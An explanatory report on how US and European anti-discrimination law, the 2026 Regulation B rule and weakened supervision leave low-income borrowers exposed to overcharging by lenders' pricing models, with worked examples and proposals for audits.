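In 2016, Kenya capped bank lending rates at four percentage points above the central bank's base rate, initially 14.5%, but exempted the phone lender M-Shwari. *Interest rate caps, competition, and strategic borrowing* estimates that the exemption preserved credit for high-risk borrowers, who would have lost all of it under a uniform cap. These borrowers paid M-Shwari's much higher price, while the cap held down prices for people banks were willing to serve.

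## Discrimination law and its limits for poor borrowers

US law does not stop a lender from charging people more because they are poor. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating based on traits such as race, sex and age, on income from public assistance, or on the use of rights under federal consumer credit law, such as the right to dispute a debt, but it does not cover low income.

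Suppose two women each live on $1,800 a month, one from wages and the other from disability benefits. Discrimination law allows a lender to charge both of them more because their income is low, but not to charge the second woman more because her income comes from benefits. Lenders may also consider whether a benefit is likely to continue, so the second woman can still get a worse offer if her payments are due to end soon.

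Because income is not a protected ground, lenders can also offer low-income customers a discount without an exemption.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A lender does this if it puts race into its model, or if it raises rates in certain postcodes because most of the residents are Black. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a power company's diploma and test requirements kept Black workers out of better jobs but had little to do with doing those jobs well.

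Disparate-impact claims usually have three steps. Suppose a lender's software adds a markup of two percentage points for applicants who seem to be comparing offers and five points for those who don't. The software doesn't use race, but 60% of Black borrowers and 40% of white borrowers get the larger markup. The average markup is then 3.8 points for Black borrowers and 3.2 points for white borrowers.

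1. The borrowers have to identify the practice and show that it harms a protected group more. Here, Black borrowers pay 0.6 points more on average, or about $30 on a one-year, $5,000 loan.
2. The lender has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. It could easily justify a gap due to default risk, but this markup comes on top of the rate that covers risk.
3. The borrowers can still win if the lender could reasonably meet the same need with a practice that does less harm, such as charging everyone the same markup.

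At the second step, the lender might argue that it only charges what the market will bear. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a "market forces" defence from a mortgage lender that let its loan officers and brokers add charges unrelated to credit risk. Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid more for the same risk, and they read the case law as allowing lenders to justify such gaps only by creditworthiness. If they are right, the markup in the example would fail this step. The Countrywide ruling is a useful precedent, but it only let the case proceed and it concerned human discretion, so it does not settle how courts would treat pricing software.

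Whether extra profit counts as a business need at the second step also affects the third. Suppose a fifth of the applicants are Black and people react to prices as in the earlier markup example, where some were quick to walk away and others were slow. The most profitable single markup would be about 3.4 points, and the lender would earn about 9% less than with two markups. If extra profit counts as a business need, the lender can argue that a single markup does not meet it as well. If only risk and cost count, the 9% is irrelevant. A single markup would also make customers who compare offers pay 1.4 points more, including the 40% of Black borrowers who had been getting the smaller markup.

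If the larger markup fell mainly on poor borrowers but equally on every race, sex and other protected group, those borrowers would fail the test at its first step, however large the markup.

### The 2026 rule

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the test. Since 21 July the regulation has stated that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. A neutral criterion now breaks the rules only if it stands in for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, but the Bureau adopted it as proposed.

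The Bureau's main argument rests on the statute's wording. ECOA makes it illegal to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other listed traits. Other laws go further. The Fair Housing Act, for example, also forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to a result and not a motive. The Supreme Court treated that phrase as central in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. ECOA has no such phrase. The Bureau adds that regulators originally based the effects test only on congressional committee reports, which Congress did not enact as law.

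The CFPB also believes that the effects test harms borrowers. It is concerned that lenders avoid new methods that could widen access to credit because they cannot predict how these will affect each group, and that the test adds to the burden on companies using AI models. It also argues that the test pushes lenders to adjust their results by race, which raises constitutional problems. But it treats these points as secondary because, in its view, "policy cannot override the law".

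Critics also argue from the statute's text. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote ECOA. A 1976 Senate report states that courts and agencies may "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Other commenters noted that ECOA tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The Bureau replied that intent ranges from recklessness to deliberate harm.

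The critics' best evidence is probably the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending. Like ECOA, it forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau responds that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that two similarly worded bans on lending discrimination have different meanings because one has an exemption for appraisers.

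Critics also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. In the markup example, the higher prices could arise without anyone at the lender thinking about race. The software found that some people accept higher prices, and those people were more often Black. Under the new rule, borrowers would have to show that the lender chose or used the pattern because of race.

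People on public assistance could lose out even if a court decides that ECOA covers disparate impact. The statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and age, but uses "because" for income from public assistance. One consumer group told the Bureau that Congress chose the first phrase to cover disparate impact. A court that accepted this argument might conclude that the second phrase does not cover it. The Bureau attributes the different wording to grammar and notes that *Griggs* used both expressions, apparently interchangeably. Benefit recipients would therefore have a stronger claim if a court rejected the Bureau's overall view but accepted its point about grammar.

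The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover "acts or practices" but now covers only words and images, and advertising aimed at one group does not count as discouraging others. NCLC predicts that lenders will advertise their best loans to selected audiences and steer other people to subprime ones. This could affect prices because a borrower who never sees the cheaper offer has less reason to reject the expensive one.

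### The lawsuits and the law that remains

Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), these plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The losing side will probably appeal, and Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

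The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The case challenges the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, discouragement, and limits on special credit programmes that lenders run for disadvantaged groups.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA, because courts decide what the statute means, but their chances are uncertain. According to the Bureau, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, with little analysis of the statute's text, and two have assumed without deciding that the claims are possible. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that no appeals court has definitively ruled them out, and it advises lenders to keep testing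 their models. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases. The FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact. The plaintiffs in the Washington case object that the rule makes ECOA differ from it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The difference matters for poorer borrowers because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-repair loans, but not most of the small loans that people without property take out. A homeowner who borrows $3,000 online to fix her roof may have a disparate-impact claim, while a tenant who borrows the same amount at the same price to fix her car does not.

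The Fair Housing Act also does not prohibit discrimination against people because they receive public assistance. If the Bureau's reading of ECOA prevails, they will have no federal disparate-impact claim on that ground for any type of loan.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) published a proposal in January that, according to NCLC, would repeal its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act, and it published a further proposal in August. A repeal would make cases harder to argue, but it would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

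State law may now offer personal-loan borrowers their best chance of challenging discrimination. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has at least one credit discrimination statute, and that those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are strong. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that civil rights protections in lending and other areas remain enforceable, according to Smith (2026), *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

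New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which was adopted in December 2025 and applies to home lending, comes closer than most to protecting poor people. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the Mortgage Bankers Association's claim that state officials have named minimum income requirements and credit history among the practices the rule covers. The association also argues that the rule makes the lender prove that no less discriminatory method was available, instead of leaving the borrower to find one. Someone refused for having a low income would still have to show that the income requirement harms a protected group.

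The association sued New Jersey on 3 September. It argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. It also objects that people can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. This objection is reasonable because a lender's applicants may differ greatly from the general population. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero wrote.

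### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step of the test gives lenders a reason to look for a fairer model before anyone sues. They can do this because many models can predict default about equally well while treating groups quite differently. A lender builds its usual model, then trains alternatives by dropping variables, changing settings or giving some past loans more weight. It compares each model's accuracy and the gap between groups, then chooses one. The figures below are invented.

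| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Black approvals per 100 white approvals, at equal numbers of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 50% | 35% | 70 |
| One variable dropped | 69.8% | 50% | 40% | 80 |
| Some past loans weighted more | 69.1% | 49% | 42% | 86 |
| Ten variables dropped | 65.0% | 45% | 41% | 91 |

The second model is an easy improvement because it narrows the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The last model has the best ratio but approves fewer people in both groups than the third, so choosing by ratio alone would be a mistake. The dispute is over the third model, which approves many more Black applicants than the original but is 0.9 points less accurate.

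Whether 0.9 points matters depends partly on the test data. If the lender tests its models on 30,000 loans and 3,000 default, each AUC could be off by about one point through chance, so the third model might be as accurate as the original. But chance affects two models in much the same way when the lender tests them on the same loans, so the difference between them is more certain than either score. A lender that tries hundreds of models may also find one that looks fairer by luck, and should check its choice on loans it didn't use in the search.

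Upstart's case shows how hard it is to agree on the trade-off. After the Student Borrower Protection Center compared the company's quotes for Howard and New York University graduates, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed in 2020 to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor Upstart's lending. In its third report, in 2022, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones and identified a possible alternative with a smaller gap. The final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse over whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model. The monitor had access that few outsiders get, but it could not make the company accept its advice. Relman Colfax now helps represent the plaintiffs in the Washington lawsuit.

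In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its automated underwriting. According to the state, Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models and to report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations.

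The college variable probably also counted against white students from poor families, who are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates. The state challenged the variable because of its effect by race, so the challenge would have helped those students only because the variable also harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

A lender could run the same search by income, since it already has the data. It could add columns to the table for applicants from low- and high-income households. The Bureau's rule neither forbids this nor gives lenders a reason to do it.

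A search by race is now legally riskier. The new rule forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs to advantage or disadvantage people by race. A white applicant whom the original model would have accepted could argue that the lender chose the third model to favour Black applicants. The lender could reply that its model treats everyone with the same financial record alike. It is unclear which argument would win. Husch Blackwell reads the rule as a sign that lenders may still check their results by group, but the Bureau declined requests to write that into the regulation.

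### When a blind model is wrong

ECOA forbids lenders to use race or sex in a credit decision, even to correct a mistake. Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women have identical credit files. Twelve of the men and eight of the women will default, so a model that does not use sex estimates a 10% risk for everyone. The table uses the one-year formula with costs of 10% to show what each group pays and what it would pay if the price matched its risk.

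| | Actual default risk | Break-even rate | Rate from the blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8% | 19.6% | 22.2% |
| Men | 12% | 25.0% | 22.2% |

The women pay 2.6 points too much and the men 2.8 points too little, though the lender has treated everyone exactly alike.

The lender could correct the prices by giving the model each borrower's sex, but that would be disparate treatment, which the law bans. Whether the ban helps or harms a disadvantaged group depends on whether the model underestimates or overestimates the group's risk. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, the model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers', so the ban makes loans more expensive for women and cheaper for Black borrowers.

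Lifting the ban would also raise the price for a man with a perfect payment record because other men default more often. ECOA was meant to prevent this kind of group judgement.

A better solution is to find facts that explain the difference. If the women in the example default less because they keep larger savings, the lender can add bank-account data and offer lower prices to everyone with savings, including men. This is legal, but it works only if the lender can find and measure the right fact.

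Income is different because lenders may use it. If a model overestimates the risk of low-income borrowers, a lender can correct the error directly. A lender can also correct a model that underestimates their risk, which would make their loans more expensive. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores underestimate risk in this way for people from poorer families. Making income a protected trait could prevent both corrections.

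### Why policing the inputs fails

Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that controlling the information a model receives no longer prevents discrimination. She considers three versions of this approach: removing race and sex, removing variables that stand in for them, and allowing only variables that a regulator has approved.

Removing race from a model does little if the remaining data reveal it. A model given a person's address, college, bank and shopping habits can often treat Black and white applicants differently without a variable for race. Proxies are hard to remove because 50 facts together may be a good proxy for race even if none is on its own. A list of approved inputs would also have to leave out much of the alternative data that helps people with little credit history. Even generally accepted inputs, such as income, partly reflect past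 discrimination. Gillis's simulations with mortgage data also show that removing an input can widen the gap between groups.

She proposes that a regulator test each lender's pricing software by running it on a fixed set of realistic applicants and comparing the prices that different groups receive. Because the applicants would be the same for every lender, the regulator could see whether one company's prices create larger gaps than another's without waiting for people to borrow and complain.

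In the markup example, running the software would reveal the 0.6-point gap, while someone who only inspected the inputs would see a harmless-looking variable about comparing offers. The regulator could also group applicants by income and check whether low-income people pay more than equally risky people with higher incomes.

The test does not settle how large a gap is acceptable or which reasons justify it, so someone still has to decide whether an extra markup for people who don't shop around is a legitimate business practice. The new Regulation B takes the opposite approach, because it covers a lender's reasons for choosing its criteria and not the prices they produce.

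### European law and proposals to protect poor people

European law also mostly leaves financial status unprotected. The main EU directives against discrimination in the sale of goods and services cover ethnic origin and sex. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open list that includes "social origin" and "property", but it mainly binds EU institutions and governments. The new consumer credit directive forbids discrimination on any Charter ground in the conditions for getting a loan. It is unclear whether "property" covers a low income, and lenders may still offer different conditions if they can justify them by objective criteria. A lender could easily defend a higher rate based on default risk, but would find it harder to defend one based on a borrower's lack of alternatives.

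Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give examples of how algorithms can sort people unfairly without using any protected trait. Dutch insurers charged customers more for car insurance if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. An online shop might notice that users of a certain web browser pay less attention to prices, and charge them more. The second example closely resembles a lender's markup on borrowers who do not compare offers.

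Some discrimination laws, such as ECOA, have a closed list of protected grounds, while others have an open list that lets a court add new ones. Under a closed list, lenders know in advance what is forbidden, but software can create groups that nobody thought to list. An open list could cover those groups, but a lender would not know whether its pricing was legal until a court had decided.

Some countries have instead added poverty to the list of protected grounds. Since 2016, France has banned discrimination based on vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, and Belgian law bans discrimination based on wealth. An Irish bill introduced in 2021 would have added socio-economic disadvantage. Britain's Equality Act does not make poverty a protected ground, and its duty to consider socio-economic inequality applies to public bodies, not private lenders.

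If poverty were added to the list, the law would be harder to apply to credit than to renting a flat or opening a bank account. Lenders need to know borrowers' incomes to judge whether they can afford the payments, and a lender that ignored income would make more loans that people could not repay. A workable law would have to let lenders use income to estimate risk but forbid them to charge poorer people a larger markup. To enforce it, a regulator would need each lender's costs and repayment records, which borrowers do not have.

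## Who checks the lenders

Borrowers can't see how a lender set their price, so only someone with access to the lender's records can find an overcharge. In the United States, that access depends on whether the lender is a bank.

### Who can look inside a model

| Who | Power over a bank | Power over a fintech company without a bank charter | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank examiners | Regular examinations, with no need to suspect wrongdoing | Inspection of the work it does for a bank | Models, loan files, internal tests |
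| CFPB | Regular examinations of banks with more than $10 billion in assets | Examinations in some markets; investigations of almost any consumer lender | The same; it can also order companies to report data |
| FTC | None | Investigations and lawsuits | Documents it demands for a case |
| State regulators | Examinations of state-chartered banks | Licensing and examinations, depending on the state | Loan files and annual reports |
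| State attorneys general | Lawsuits, but no routine inspection of national banks | Investigations and lawsuits | Documents they demand for a case |
| Borrowers who sue | Lawsuits or arbitration | Lawsuits or arbitration | What a judge or arbitrator makes the lender hand over |
| Researchers | None | None | What the lender agrees to share |

The CFPB can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. In other markets, it must first issue a rule defining which companies are large enough to examine, and it has not done so for personal instalment loans. To examine a company such as Upstart, it would have to designate the company as a risk to consumers or treat it as a service provider to banks.

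Bank examiners can also put pressure on a fintech company through its partner bank. In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, required Cross River to get the agency's approval before adding fintech partners or new credit products. When Upstart's partner is a credit union, the federal credit union regulator has less power, because it lost its authority to inspect credit unions' software suppliers at the end of 2001.

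A fintech company that opens a national bank changes who checks its loans. If Upstart and Dave open national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) will examine those banks. State examiners and the FTC will not, and the CFPB will regularly examine a bank only if its assets pass $10 billion.

Researchers have no legal right to a lender's records. Some companies cooperate, as the sellers of explanation tools did with FinRegLab, but a company that expects a bad result can refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems* argues that all algorithmic underwriting should be open to review for fairness.

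### What examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) is the most detailed public account of what examiners found inside credit models. It covers credit card and car lenders.

Examiners found that Black and Hispanic credit card applicants fared worse than white applicants in both approvals and prices, and that some of the lenders' scoring models contributed to the gaps. The examiners then used free, open-source software to search for alternative models with smaller gaps, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models, they found alternatives that appeared to predict default about as well while meaningfully narrowing the gaps. The lenders had not adequately searched for such alternatives themselves.

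Some of the car lenders' models used more than 1,000 variables, many of them outside traditional credit scoring. The lenders kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy and did not measure how much it helped. They had no clear business reason for using some variables that their own analysis had linked most closely to race or another protected trait.

The examiners also found that car lenders had not checked whether their method of choosing reasons for refusal notices was accurate, so an applicant might have received a notice that met the legal deadline but gave the wrong reasons. The CFPB told the lenders to test their methods, and the lenders reported back on their efforts.

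The CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the size of the gaps, and a finding about "institutions" may concern only one lender. It also did not compare borrowers by income or report how much the lenders earned from each group, so these findings are evidence of poor controls and racial gaps, not of overcharging. Examiners had separately looked at small loans, pay-later plans and paycheck advances, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Publishes Supervisory Highlights Focused on Deposits, Small-Dollar Lending, BNPL* (2025).

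Examiners would now struggle to repeat the card review because it relied on the disparate-impact test, which the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B. They could still require lenders to give accurate reasons for denying credit, since that requirement has not changed.

### The CFPB in late 2026

The CFPB has since done much less of this work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026) that the Bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The Bureau has started one new case under its new priorities, against Synapse, which connected fintech apps to banks. That case did not concern loan prices. The Bureau previously started between 8 and 56 cases a year, and *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) puts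 the average at about 29.

The CFPB lost 679 employees, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026. It has also proposed cutting 1,152 jobs, or 67%, which would leave fewer than 600. An appeals court blocked it from immediately making a cut of about that size, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the Bureau and its union that pauses the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026).

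The CFPB gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, and in July 2025 Congress also lowered the maximum it can receive from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for inflation.

The CFPB told GAO that it had changed its priorities to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority. It plans to leave more companies to states that have and use "ample authority" over them. This could work for a lender that an active state regulator already examines, but the CFPB has not identified which companies it means, and GAO notes that supervision varies by state. The CFPB has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with states, which had given state examiners federal help.

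The Bureau's handling of data is also in doubt. GAO said the CFPB did not answer questions about how it maintains and analyses consumer complaints, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). The Bureau's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue". A separate federal audit found that the Bureau had not promptly fixed serious security weaknesses or consistently tracked the data it holds, according to Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*. Lenders asked to hand over borrowers' records could reasonably object on these grounds.

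### New guidance from the bank regulators

Since 2011, federal regulators had advised banks to test their models and have independent staff challenge them. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, keeps much of the advice but adds that supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance problems.

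The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Cross River and Pathward, two of the banks behind many online loans, are both well below $30 billion. The guidance may still apply to them, because it can cover smaller banks whose activities go beyond traditional community banking, as theirs seem to.

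The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and it excludes software that only follows fixed rules. A program that estimates default risk is clearly a model, but a fixed table that adds eight percentage points to the rate for anyone with a score below 660 may not be. The table could still cost a borrower more than an error in the risk estimate would.

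The OCC (2026) said the change would reduce "unnecessary burden" and focus examinations on the largest risks. The regulators also cited changes in technology and feedback from banks. Their case is strongest for small banks with a few simple models, which gain little from expensive reviews. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old guidance suited language models badly but criticises the OCC for removing it without a replacement.

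Language models and AI agents fall outside the April guidance. On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, but ordinary predictive models stay under the April guidance, according to a footnote (OCC, 2026). These include most models that predict loan defaults.

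The framework suggests stricter controls where a mistake would do more harm. For example, a simple program that can move money may need closer oversight than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no requirements for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC wants to encourage innovation, treat all technologies alike and update the document as AI changes.

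Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address AI models that refuse loans to creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also thinks the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk and neglects the responsibility of bank boards.

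The charge of inconsistency has some support. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework does not require banks to decide how much AI risk they will accept, but suggests that boards may do so. The complaint about boards is weaker, because the framework does discuss their role, though it leaves that role optional. Refused applicants still have a right under Regulation B to be told why, whatever the OCC tells its examiners. The independent audits of lending models that Better Markets calls for would change more, because no federal rule now clearly requires them.

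Examiners can still act when a bank breaks the law. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for protected traits, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). But regulators have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators in October to reverse this, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Under the OCC's revised standards, a community bank may avoid enforcement action for a practice that would trigger it at a large one, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. This may benefit smaller partner banks.

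### Arbitration and private lawsuits

Borrowers who suspect an overcharge can try to sue, and a court can order the lender to hand over its model and loan records. Many online loan contracts prevent this by sending disputes to a private arbitrator and barring group claims.

If a lender overcharges 10,000 borrowers by $150 each, their combined claim is $1.5 million, enough to pay lawyers and a statistician. A borrower who goes to arbitration alone would have to prove the same thing about the software to recover $150. Almost nobody would try, and the arbitrator might not order the lender to produce data on its other customers. Hearings are usually private, so other borrowers may not learn of a win.

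The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that companies can enforce arbitration clauses that ban group claims, even where state law would forbid such bans. The CFPB adopted a rule against the bans in 2017, but Congress repealed it the same year and barred the Bureau from issuing a similar one without new legislation.

Companies argue that arbitration is quicker and cheaper for a customer with an individual complaint, and that class actions often pay customers little. This is fair for a billing error, which a borrower can prove with her own statements. It is much less convincing for a hidden markup, which only a comparison of many borrowers can reveal.

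Some borrowers keep the right to go to court. Federal law forbids mandatory arbitration in most home mortgages and in loans covered by the Military Lending Act. Some lenders let customers reject an arbitration clause in writing within a set period, often 30 or 60 days, but few borrowers are likely to know by then that they have a dispute. Lawyers have also filed thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, which can be expensive for a company that has agreed to pay the fees.

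Arbitration clauses do not bind government agencies, because the agencies never signed the contract. An attorney general can therefore sue over the $1.5 million even if no borrower can. This makes cuts to public enforcement matter more for online loans than they would if customers could easily sue together.

### What an audit for overcharging would need

An auditor could measure overcharging by comparing what a lender earns from poorer and richer borrowers. Coots and colleagues applied this test to race and sex. The table lists the records an auditor would need.

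| Record | Why the auditor needs it | Who routinely collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment, fee and recovery on each loan | To calculate the lender's return | The Federal Reserve, for cards and mortgages at the largest banks |
| Rates offered, including those the customer refused | To see whether people with few alternatives get higher markups | The CFPB, for mortgages |
| The lender's risk estimate when it made the offer | To separate a wrong estimate from a deliberate markup | No authority, for online personal loans |
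| The borrower's income | To compare poorer and richer borrowers | The CFPB, for mortgages; the Federal Reserve, for cards at the largest banks |
| Funding and running costs | To estimate the break-even rate | Regulators, mostly as company-wide totals |

No US authority appears to collect the full set of this data for online personal loans. Credit agencies record balances and missed payments, but usually not interest rates or incomes. Some states keep databases of individual payday loans, mainly to enforce limits on borrowing. Britain's FCA collects more detail from payday lenders, including each loan's price and the borrower's income.

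Lenders are reluctant to share their risk estimates, which auditors need to work out why borrowers were charged too much. Suppose a lender charges a group of low-income borrowers 27.2% on one-year loans. It estimates that 10% of them will default, so with costs of 10% its break-even rate is 22.2%. If only 8% default, the true break-even rate is 19.6%. The borrowers paid 7.6 percentage points more than that, five from the markup and 2.6 from the wrong estimate. Without the lender's estimate, an auditor would see only the 7.6-point total and would not know whether the lender should fix its model or its markup.

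The audit also needs many loans, because a few extra defaults can change a group's average return a lot. At a 10% default risk and a 22.2% rate, a comparison of two income groups with 1,000 loans each could easily be off by three percentage points. With 10,000 loans in each group, the likely error falls to about one point. Auditors could therefore check a large lender quite precisely, but might have to combine several years of a small lender's loans.

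Another difficulty is that Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep application records for only 25 months, so a lender could delete them before a three-year loan ends. The rule may not cover a rate request that the lender treats as an inquiry, so the lender could delete records of refused offers even sooner.

The CFPB could collect most of this information without a new law. It can order lenders to report on their business, as it did with pay-later companies, and could ask for loan records without names or addresses. It does not appear to have used this power to compare what poorer and richer people pay for online personal loans. State regulators could ask the lenders they license for the same records, but they would have no such authority over a national bank.
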